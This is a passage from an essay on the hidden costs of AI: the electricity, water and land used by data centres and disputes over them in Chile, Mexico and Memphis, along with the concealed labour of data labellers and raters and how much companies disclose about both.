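Riofrancos describes how the term "extractivism" spread from natural resources to cities, digital platforms and stock markets, until writers could apply it to nearly anything.

Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler applied the idea of extraction to AI in *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), an essay with a large diagram. They followed an Amazon Echo smart speaker from mines through factories and data centres to the scrapheap. They calculated that a child earning a dollar a day in a Congolese cobalt mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Jeff Bezos made in one day in early 2018. The calculation is correct for daily earnings of $275 million. It conveys the difference in income well, but it doesn't show how much of the child's cobalt is in the speaker, which has no battery.

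In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Crawford argues that the industry takes minerals, cheap labour and data in much the same way. One of her examples is a US government collection of police mugshots, which researchers use to test face recognition. The people in the photographs never agreed to this use, and the collection contains nothing about their lives or what happened to them.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias go further in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), describing a new "data colonialism". They argue that companies now treat the records of people's daily lives as free for the taking, as colonisers treated inhabited land. They compare who takes the resource, who gets rich and how the takers justify it, but they do not claim that collecting data is as violent as conquest.

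Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson offer a more precise test in *On the Multiple Frontiers of Extraction* (2017). They call capital extractive in a broad sense when it profits from cooperation that it did not organise. Web text fits this definition well, because programmers built forums to help one another long before any AI company copied the answers. Labelling at an outsourcer fits Marx's account of exploitation better, since the outsourcer sets the shifts, targets and pay.

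Collecting data most resembles mining when the collector takes material without asking and leaves others with the cost. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that the bandwidth it used to serve images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs collecting material, much of it for AI. The foundation had to pay for this traffic, which benefited AI companies.

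The main difference between mining ore and copying data is that copying does not use the data up. A writer's losses, such as sales or privacy, depend on what a company does with the copy. But once ore leaves Rubaya by lorry, Congo can never sell it again.

Labour is more like ore than data in that it cannot be replaced once it is used. A content moderator cannot get back the hours she spent watching violent videos, and she may not recover her health. The comparison with mining is imperfect, though, because she receives a wage and may leave with skills and savings.

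The difference affects which remedies would help. A mining district needs money to clean up its river and another source of income before the ore runs out. For a novelist whose book is in a training set, the useful remedies are payment, a right to refuse future use, or protection from imitations.

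## Electricity, water and land for data centres

A graphics card's embodied impact is the environmental harm from making it, and its operational impact is the harm from running it. Mines, smelters and chip factories cause the embodied impact. The operational impact comes mostly from the electricity that powers and cools the card, and from the water that many data centres evaporate to remove heat.

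A data centre's water use can be measured as withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is the water it takes from a well or public supply, and consumption is the part that evaporates. Google's data centres consume about 80% of what they withdraw, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The power station that supplies the electricity also uses water. A coal, gas or nuclear plant on a river may withdraw a very large amount to condense its steam and return nearly all of it, somewhat warmer. A company that reports only the water it consumes on site omits the power station's water use.

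### What companies have measured

Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured how much electricity the company's machines used to answer prompts to its Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), about what a television uses in nine seconds. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory that support them 0.06, spare machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other overheads 0.02. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, networks outside Google's data centres and the user's own phone or computer.

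The same prompt caused 0.03 grams of carbon emissions, nearly a third of it mainly from making the hardware. That figure depends on an accounting choice. Google subtracts the clean electricity it buys, which lowers its 2024 average from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour (kWh) to 94. Without the subtraction, the electricity for one prompt would account for

0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh ≈ 0.083 g

and the total would be about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

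Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per Gemini prompt includes only what its data centres consume. The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that generating electricity for American data centres consumed about 4.5 litres of water per kWh in 2023, including evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. At that rate, generating the electricity for a Gemini prompt would consume another 1.1 millilitres, about four times as much as the data centre does.

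Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives much higher figures for its model Mistral Large 2. The French company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency on a life-cycle analysis, which counts impacts from server manufacture onwards. A 400-token reply, roughly 300 words, caused 1.14 grams of emissions and consumed 45 millilitres of water.

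| | Google: median text prompt | OpenAI: average query | Mistral: 400-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | no figure |
| Carbon | 0.03 g | no figure | 1.14 g |
| Water | 0.26 mL | about 0.3 mL | 45 mL |
| Carbon from electricity | after clean-energy purchases | no figure | local grid |
| Making the hardware | in the carbon figure | not stated | in all figures |

Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's and its carbon figure 38 times, but the published numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the companies' counting methods. The replies may also differ in length. Mistral calls its study a first approximation, partly because there is no reliable inventory of what goes into making a GPU. OpenAI's figures come from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not explain what they include.

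Mistral also reported that training the model and 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. The emissions equal those of about 18 billion replies. A company that soon replaces a model spreads the emissions and water use from training over fewer replies.

### Why tiny prompts and large totals are both true

Someone who sends Gemini 20 median prompts a day uses about 1.75 kWh a year, enough to run a kettle for just under an hour. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kWh) in 2025.

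The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) shows how far chat can account for that. It takes 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and allows a generous 1 Wh for each:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days ≈ 3.65 TWh a year

That is less than 1% of the 485 TWh used by data centres. Much of the rest goes to storing files, processing payments, streaming video and other work unrelated to generative AI. The IEA expects data centres built for AI to use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 total, so they used at most about 155 TWh in 2025. Training, image and video generation, and agents all use electricity in addition to chat.

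Agents change the sum most. For plain text, the IEA puts the chips' electricity at 0.05 to 0.31 Wh a query, depending on the model. For an agent that calls a model four to six times and reasons at length before each answer, its estimate is 50 Wh. If one in ten of those 10 billion daily requests became an agent task of this kind, the annual total would be

(9 billion × 1 Wh + 1 billion × 50 Wh) × 365 ≈ 21.5 TWh

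or about six times as much. If all of them did, it would be 182.5 TWh, more than all the AI data centres used in 2025.

The 50 Wh figure is a rough estimate from tests on openly available models. Elsworth and colleagues point out that those tests run one request at a time. A commercial service handles many at once on the same chips, which spreads the electricity over more users. But the estimate leaves out cooling, idle machines and everything else besides the GPUs.

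Google's median also does not reflect heavy use. Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts take 0.24 Wh and the other ten take 20 Wh. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 2.2 Wh, and only the average can be multiplied by the number of prompts to get a total. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of unusually demanding prompts would pull the average away from the typical prompt. The median is reasonable for telling a user how much energy a typical prompt uses, but planning a power grid requires the total.

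The IEA says the 2025 figures have probably fallen since, but no company that has published its resource use per prompt has explained how it will divide its planned computing between chat, training, video and agents.

### World and national totals

Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, when total consumption was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust*. Their use grew by 17% that year, or about 70 TWh, roughly a twelfth of the growth in world demand. Air conditioners, appliances, factories and electric vehicles together added much more.

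In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand. Its November outlook raised this to roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). The agency also expects data centres' carbon emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A few sites account for a lot of the new demand. Together, 93 giant AI facilities could draw 50 gigawatts (Udinmwen, 2026, *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*). Running at full power all year, they would use about 438 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

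Data centres' share of national electricity use varies widely. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. In Ireland, the Central Statistics Office put the share at 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015.

### The industry's case

Companies point first to efficiency. Google cut the electricity used by a median Gemini prompt 33-fold in the year to May 2025, mostly through better models, so the same prompt would have taken about 8 Wh a year earlier. No other energy technology has improved that fast, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA. But greater efficiency also encourages people to use AI more and for harder tasks, so the IEA expects total electricity consumption to keep rising.

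The industry's water use is also small by national standards. The Berkeley laboratory estimates that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023. If they withdrew about 80 billion litres, that was less than 0.02% of the water the whole country withdrew in 2015. The power stations that supplied them consumed about 12 times as much, but even that is a small part of the national total, most of which goes to farms and power stations.

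Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, says it collects about $26 in tax from them for every dollar it spends on serving them. But Virginia gave up $928 million in the 2023 financial year by exempting data centre equipment from sales tax, according to the state legislature's audit commission. Taxpayers across the state bear the cost of that exemption, while the county keeps its revenue. The commission also found that about a third of Virginia's data centres stood near homes, where neighbours may complain of noise and the loss of open land.

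National averages of electricity and water use do not show how a data centre affects the people living beside it, because a town draws its water from particular wells and its power through particular lines. Kauf reports that 19 of the 21 large AI data centres that companies are building in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Some sites also take up a lot of land. Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, occupies about nine square kilometres of former farmland.

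### Water in Cerrillos and Querétaro

Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of Santiago, during a drought that had lasted for most of a decade. Residents who read the company's environmental filing found that it provided for 169 litres of water a second. Continuous use at that rate would come to 14.6 million litres a day, enough for about 97,000 people at 150 litres each. Cerrillos had about 81,000 residents at the 2017 census. Regulators have to assess the maximum in a filing, although a data centre may use far less.

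The residents formed a campaign group, Mosacat, to oppose the project. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly withdrew Google's permit because the review had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer beneath the city. That September, Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Air cooling saves local water but usually takes more electricity, so part of the burden moves to the grid and the places that supply it.

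Querétaro, a dry state in central Mexico, has attracted data-centre operators including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Residents of towns near the new sites have complained of taps that run dry for days, and the state suffered a severe drought in 2024. Microsoft says it cools its site there with outside air for about 95% of the year and used 40 million litres of water in its 2025 financial year. That would supply roughly 730 people at 150 litres a day, which is far too little to explain a statewide shortage.

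Microsoft's water use could matter to a village that shares a well with a data centre, and Microsoft is only one operator. The evidence from Querétaro shows that water is scarce and that the industry has grown, but not how much of any town's shortage the data centres caused. To find out, hydrologists would need each operator's monthly water use and the levels of nearby wells. Demand for cooling water peaks on the hottest days, so an annual total can understate the pressure on a supply in the weeks when it is lowest.

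### Gas turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in south-west Memphis in 2024, near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood already surrounded by industry. The site needed power sooner than the grid could supply it, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs, and thermal images suggested that 33 were running. The county had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that needed no permit for the first year. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15.

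Air measurements have given mixed results. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 79% immediately around the site. Tests that the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they lasted only two days and did not include ozone, which forms from turbine exhaust in sunlight. Neither result shows how much pollution residents breathed in over a year. Permanent monitors in Boxtown, with readings from before the turbines arrived, would have given a much better estimate.

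The city council set aside a quarter of the property tax it collects from xAI for neighbourhoods within five miles. This is an unusually direct way to compensate the people affected, though it does not reduce the pollution.

Some data centre developers are building their own gas plants because they would have to wait years for a grid connection. The IEA's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that 15 to 27 GW of such plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A data centre that relies on them needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load.

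### Electricity bills and the ballot

A new data centre can lower or raise its neighbours' electricity bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power stations and lines and sells 10 billion kWh a year, so it has to recover 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kWh a year. If the existing equipment can supply it, the cost per kWh falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $400 million a year, the cost rises to 11.7 cents for everyone, unless the regulator makes the data centre pay for the expansion.

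Kauf compares American states and countries in Europe and Asia from 2019 to 2024 and finds that places where demand grew did not necessarily see higher prices. This is a reason not to blame every increase on data centres, but the period ended before most of the AI construction. The clearest evidence of a cost comes from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. Its independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay power stations to be available in 2025–26. That is roughly $140 for each of the region's about 67 million people, though businesses pay part of it.

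Forecasts can overstate electricity demand because developers apply to connect far more data centres than they build. In Texas, applications from large users, mostly data centres, had passed 230 GW by January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. If a utility builds for customers who never arrive, its other customers have to pay for the equipment. Regulators can limit this risk by requiring deposits or minimum payments from developers.

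On 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water and air pollution. The results are strong evidence of hostility in those places, but they may not represent other towns, because opponents had often worked to get a measure onto the ballot and towns that welcomed a data centre had less reason to hold a vote.

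A local vote can protect a town's land and wells but may not protect its residents from higher electricity bills. If a town in the PJM region rejects a data centre and the developer builds it elsewhere on the same grid, the town's residents may still help pay for the extra power stations.

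## How the interface hides the people and materials

Residents of a town can vote on a data centre because they know where it is, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe sees only a text box and an answer. The screen doesn't show where the servers are, where their copper came from, or who made the judgements that shaped the reply. Critics often call the labour behind AI invisible, but the word covers several problems, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

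### Four meanings of "invisible"

The work of a woman in Nairobi who rates a chatbot's answers can be overlooked in several ways. Users may not know that raters exist. The company may conceal her work, for instance by forbidding her to name it as the client. The designers may have left her out without meaning to hide anything, since the interface has no obvious place to list raters. Or people may know about the work and not value it.

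Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People infer it from signs, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which signs count depends on the setting. An employer sees the clean floor but may treat the cleaner as a "non-person". On a hospital ward everyone sees the nurse, but few people count calming a frightened patient as work. The article also covers settings where neither the worker nor the product is in view, as the management research podcast Talking About Organizations notes. Rating a model's outputs comes close to this, because the ratings are absorbed into the model's weights.

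Information can help users who don't know, but ending concealment takes a change in contracts or in the law. Neither will raise the pay of someone whose work people see and look down on. Being seen can also be a burden, and a labeller unknown to the customer can be under constant watch by the firm. Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said in WageIndicator's account of an online event, *Data workers and AI*, that firms like to have monitoring software on workers' cameras to check that nobody else is using the account.

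### Names for hidden labour

Writers have coined several terms for this kind of labour, with different meanings. Gray and Suri's *ghost work* is paid work that companies assign, collect and pay for through software, so that clients and customers rarely deal with a person. The term describes the conditions of the job, so a lawyer and a student can both do ghost work.

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi introduced the term *heteromation* in 2014 for computer systems that get valuable work from people for little or no pay. The term covers the work of unpaid users, such as a shopper who scans her own groceries or a chatbot user who presses the thumbs-down button, though neither is doing ghost work.

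In a 2018 essay, Astra Taylor uses *fauxtomation* to mean automation that is partly for show. She describes a restaurant customer who marvelled that an app knew his food would be ready early, until the woman behind the counter told him that she had sent the message. Jathan Sadowski's narrower term *Potemkin AI*, also from 2018, means a service that a company sells as AI while people do the work. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

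At a WageIndicator event, the sociologist Antonio Casilli described a company that sold "smart" security cameras to European supermarkets, supposedly able to interpret shoppers' behaviour. About 120 people in a shared house in Antananarivo, Madagascar, were watching the footage day and night. They earned the equivalent of €100 a month, and some received part of their pay in rice, beans and sugar.

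A chatbot's answer is computed by the model, so the term "Potemkin AI" is wrong for it unless a person is secretly typing. The term "ghost work" fits raters who work through platforms, but it fits Sama's staff less well because they had an office, a salary and supervisors.

In 2020, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford proposed the term *enchanted determinism* for the way enthusiasts describe AI as both magical, because nobody can fully explain how it works, and reliably accurate. If nobody can explain a result, nobody seems answerable for it. The phrase "the model learned to be polite" has a little of this effect, because it leaves out the managers who decided what raters should count as polite.

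### The voice in the text box

Chatbots usually refer to themselves as "I", as though one speaker had composed the reply. Developers encourage this through fine-tuning examples and system prompt instructions. In 2024, Michelle Cohn and colleagues showed 2,165 Americans answers that used either "I" or "the system". People rated the answers with "I" as more accurate and less risky on only one of the topics. Adding a spoken voice affected accuracy ratings more consistently.

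A chatbot's single voice hides the people behind it. Companies can't trace a sentence back to those people, but they could list the kinds of work that went into the model, the firms that supplied that work and the countries where people did it.

Fast replies also make an answer look effortless. For a chatbot this is partly right, since the raters finished their work months earlier. But people can respond quickly too. In 2011 Michael Bernstein and colleagues at MIT paid Mechanical Turk workers a small retainer to stand by, so that a group of them could start on a request within about two seconds.

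The interface also hides electricity use. A long agent task may use about 200 times as much electricity as a typical text prompt, but a user with a monthly subscription often pays the same for either and isn't shown how much electricity was used.

### People as a line of code

*The cultural work of microwork* (Irani, 2015) describes the interface that programmers used to hire workers through Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed this September. A programmer could post thousands of tasks with a few lines of code and receive the finished work, the time each person had taken, and a string of letters and numbers in place of a name. Jeff Bezos introduced the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service", a play on software-as-a-service, the business of renting out programs over the internet.

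Programmers learn to use software without asking how it works inside. Irani argues that Mechanical Turk extended this habit to people, so that managing 60,000 temporary workers felt like writing a program. Some programmers called the workers the "Human API", after the interface through which one program calls another. One blogger traced his use of the nickname to Wamique, a support worker whose colleagues gave it to him when a program that sorted emails broke and he took over the sorting.

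Workers had trouble pursuing complaints. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned work on a large scale, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. If a customer's time is worth $60 an hour, a minute spent on an email costs a dollar, as much as 20 five-cent tasks. Customers therefore let software decide whom to pay, often by majority vote. If two of three workers gave a picture the same label, the third could go unpaid, even if the third was right. Amazon let customers refuse payment without giving a reason.

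Companies also had a financial reason to look like software businesses. At an industry panel Irani attended, an investor said that software businesses had "a higher multiplier in the market" than labour businesses. If investors valued labour firms at twice their revenue and software firms at eight times, a firm with $10 million in revenue would be valued at $20 million if it looked like a labour firm and $80 million if it looked like a software firm.

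Sharon Chiarella, the Amazon vice-president responsible for the site, told Irani that showing customers so little about workers made hiring quicker and kept customers from discriminating by race or gender. Anonymity can protect workers in this way, but customers could still filter them by country. Irani heard a group of engineers joke about blocking anyone who correctly answered a question about cricket, to catch Indians who had misreported where they lived.

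Irani spent four years around the industry and, with Six Silberman, ran a website for the workers, so she was not a neutral observer. In *interrupting invisibilities*, they argue that Mechanical Turk ran smoothly only because it kept workers isolated from employers, journalists and one another. Their website was an attempt to reduce that isolation.

### Secrecy agreements, code names and suppliers

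Interface design hides workers from users, and contracts often stop workers from making themselves known. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, labels data for five platforms at between five and 25 US cents a task. She told the news agency AFP that one of her employers had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work, but she could not name the firm because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement (Rojas, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, 2025).

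Protecting customers' privacy doesn't require hiding the name of a firm that owes someone money. Secrecy can even harm the customers it is meant to protect, since it was Sama's workers who revealed that people were watching footage from Meta's smart glasses.

Code names keep workers from finding out what they are working on. In 2023, *The Verge* interviewed annotators who had worked on projects called Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. Code names protect unreleased products from competitors, but they also mean that an annotator who wants to complain to the client, or refuse to work for it, may not know which company it is.

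A long chain of suppliers can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Casilli describes how an American company hired a Chinese platform to recruit data workers. The Chinese platform passed the job to a Japanese one, which passed it to a Spanish one, which recruited people in France. Their data then went back to the United States. A worker in France would have to go through three intermediaries to learn who the client was, and the client might not know who she was either.

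Layers of contractors also let companies assign responsibility for working conditions to a supplier when the workers become known. After GlobalLogic dismissed raters who had worked on Google's Gemini, a Google spokesman told AFP that GlobalLogic, "as the employer", was responsible for their conditions. Google added that it holds suppliers to a code of conduct and audits them.

### Is hiding the work a wrong?

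The main objections to hiding the work are that customers cannot press for better conditions at a supplier they have never heard of, and that workers lose credit for what they did and sometimes the proof that they did it. Hiding the work also lets the company sell a product that seems to have learned everything by itself.

An obvious objection is that shoppers don't see the labour behind other products either. Few people know who picked the tomatoes in a tin or sewed the shirt they are wearing. If that is wrong, almost all trade is wrong, and a modern economy would be impossible if buyers had to meet everyone who supplied them.

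In *Capital*, Marx argued that markets make relations between people look like relations between things, because the things people exchange connect them to others they have never met. A coat's price comes to seem like a property of the coat, as its weight is, when it depends on how people have organised their work. He called this commodity fetishism.

People often talk about AI in the same way. The sentence "AI replaced the translators" describes a thing acting on people. A fuller version is that an employer stopped paying translators and bought a service from a company that had trained its model partly on translators' work. This version includes two decisions that someone could have made differently.

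Marx did not think commodity fetishism required anyone to lie, or that telling people about the labour would end it. He compared the discovery that labour lies behind value to the discovery of the gases in air, which did not change the air. On his account, a notice about raters at the bottom of a chat window would not remove the fetishism, because people would still relate to one another through things with prices.

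The shop-shelf reply is right that leaving workers out of a product's design is not wrong in itself, and neither is a customer's ignorance. But a manufacturer that forbids its seamstresses to say whose shirts they sew is doing something different from a shop that doesn't list them. Buyers can also find out more about shirts than the reply suggests. American law requires clothes to be labelled with their country of origin, and Nike published a list of its factories in 2005 after years of campaigning. In Indonesia, where garment workers often don't know which company is responsible for them, a union project is using an open database of factories to make the supply chain easier to follow.

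### A product that imitates a person

The most important difference between chatbots and goods in a shop is that a chatbot's hidden workers may be able to see what users say, whereas a seamstress learns nothing about the person who buys the shirt. Katya, the writer who worked through Mercor, read real users' conversations in order to score them. One data worker in Casilli's research listened to recordings from Microsoft's voice assistant, Cortana, to check that the software had transcribed them correctly. People may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger. An interface that hides the reviewers can therefore mislead users about their privacy, so even users who don't care about labour conditions have a reason to object.

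Imitation can also conceal a person completely. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan data labeller who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then started a second job as the human behind AI sex bots. Software told him which character to play, and he exchanged sexual messages with lonely people who he suspected were in the United States. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. His correspondents may have believed they were writing to a machine or to the character, but they did not know about him. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine, but Asia's case calls for a warning that they are dealing with a human.

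Unlike a shirt, a chatbot can also answer questions about its own origins. The developer influences those answers through training and the system prompt, so if a reply credits only the company, the company could change it. Marx once wrote a few lines for commodities that could speak, in which they talk about their value but never mention the people who made them.

Imitation matters less to the question of credit. A user who thanks a chatbot for a gentle answer may not think of the raters who helped shape it, but readers also praise novelists without thinking of their editors. Editors have long bargained over pay and credit without their names appearing on the cover.

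### What companies disclose

Developers' own documents mention raters briefly. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 says that the company works only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe practices, but does not give a pay rate. Anthropic told AFP that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. OpenAI told AFP that it has strict rules for its suppliers on pay and safety and acts when suppliers break them.

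The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives three of its 100 points for information about this labour. One is for labour practices, meaning workers' pay, location and protections, one is for naming the main sources of new data that people made for the model, and one is for the instructions those people received. IBM earned all three, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's file on the company, gives OpenAI no points for instructions or labour practices. Meta had disclosed its instructions to these workers a year earlier and then stopped.

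Companies sometimes explain why they withhold information. For 27 of the 100 points, Anthropic's entry says that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects the company's competitive advantage. That is a sensible reason to withhold instructions for raters, which a rival could copy, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of the countries where raters live.

Companies disclose just as little about materials. Wan and colleagues found that ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models. Meta did report its emissions from training Llama 4, as 1,999 tonnes based on the local electricity supply and as zero after counting its purchases of clean energy.

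The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 17 points lower than in 2024. The researchers had made the test harder, and 55 of the 100 questions were new, so the drop overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Business customers seem to get more information than the public. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points on inputs as the rest. Someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for knowing how the developer made the model, but Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm building a product on it takes on some of the model's risks and so has a reason to ask.

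Leila Chaibi, a left-wing member of the European Parliament who helped pass the Platform Work Directive, told AFP that the AI Act does not mention click workers.

### Would users care?

Researchers could test whether learning about the people who rated a chatbot's answers changes how much users trust it and how much they would pay for it. They could tell half the users how many raters there were, where they lived and what they earned, then compare the two halves. No well-known study has done this, so predictions have to rely on experiments with other products.

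In experiments from 2011, Ryan Buell and Michael Norton had people use travel and dating websites. Some sites showed the work they were doing while the user waited, such as which airlines they were searching, and people sometimes preferred these to sites that gave identical results instantly. Those sites showed a computer's work, but Buell and two other colleagues later studied cafeteria workers. When cooks and customers could see each other, customers rated the food about 22% higher and the cooks worked faster.

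Jens Hainmueller and colleagues tested shoppers' willingness to pay by putting Fair Trade labels on coffee in 26 American supermarkets. Sales of the two most popular kinds were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with a meaningless one. Buyers of the more expensive kind also accepted an 8% price rise, but when the price of the cheaper kind rose by 9%, its sales fell by 30%.

A label on a chatbot might do worse than the Fair Trade label on coffee. An outside organisation checks the Fair Trade claim, and data work has no equally familiar certificate. Shoppers can also compare two coffees on the same shelf, whereas a chatbot's users may have other reasons to stay with it. And users who learned that strangers might read their conversations could trust the product less, however well the company paid those strangers.

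### Invisible to whom?

Fuentes, a data worker, told AFP that "we're like ghosts", but others object to the word because it takes the customer's point of view. At WageIndicator's event, Kinyua said that data labelling was not an emerging field, because she had been doing it since 2017. The organisers concluded that the label "ghost workers" makes very different people look like one anonymous mass.

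Claartje ter Hoeven, a professor at Utrecht University, has studied more than 5,000 data workers in the European Union. She said that most try the work for a while and leave, others do it alongside a main job, a small number try to live on it, and some enjoy it. A campaign that presents them all as hidden victims will misdescribe many of them, and may make it harder for those who need better pay to be seen as people with skills to bargain over.

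The work is visible in the places where people do it. Nearly everyone Koebler spoke to on a visit to Nairobi had labelled data or moderated content, or knew someone who had. When he told his Uber driver he was going to interview a data labeller, she said she labelled data too. For years a giant sign outside Sama's office in the city read "Samasource THE SOUL OF AI".
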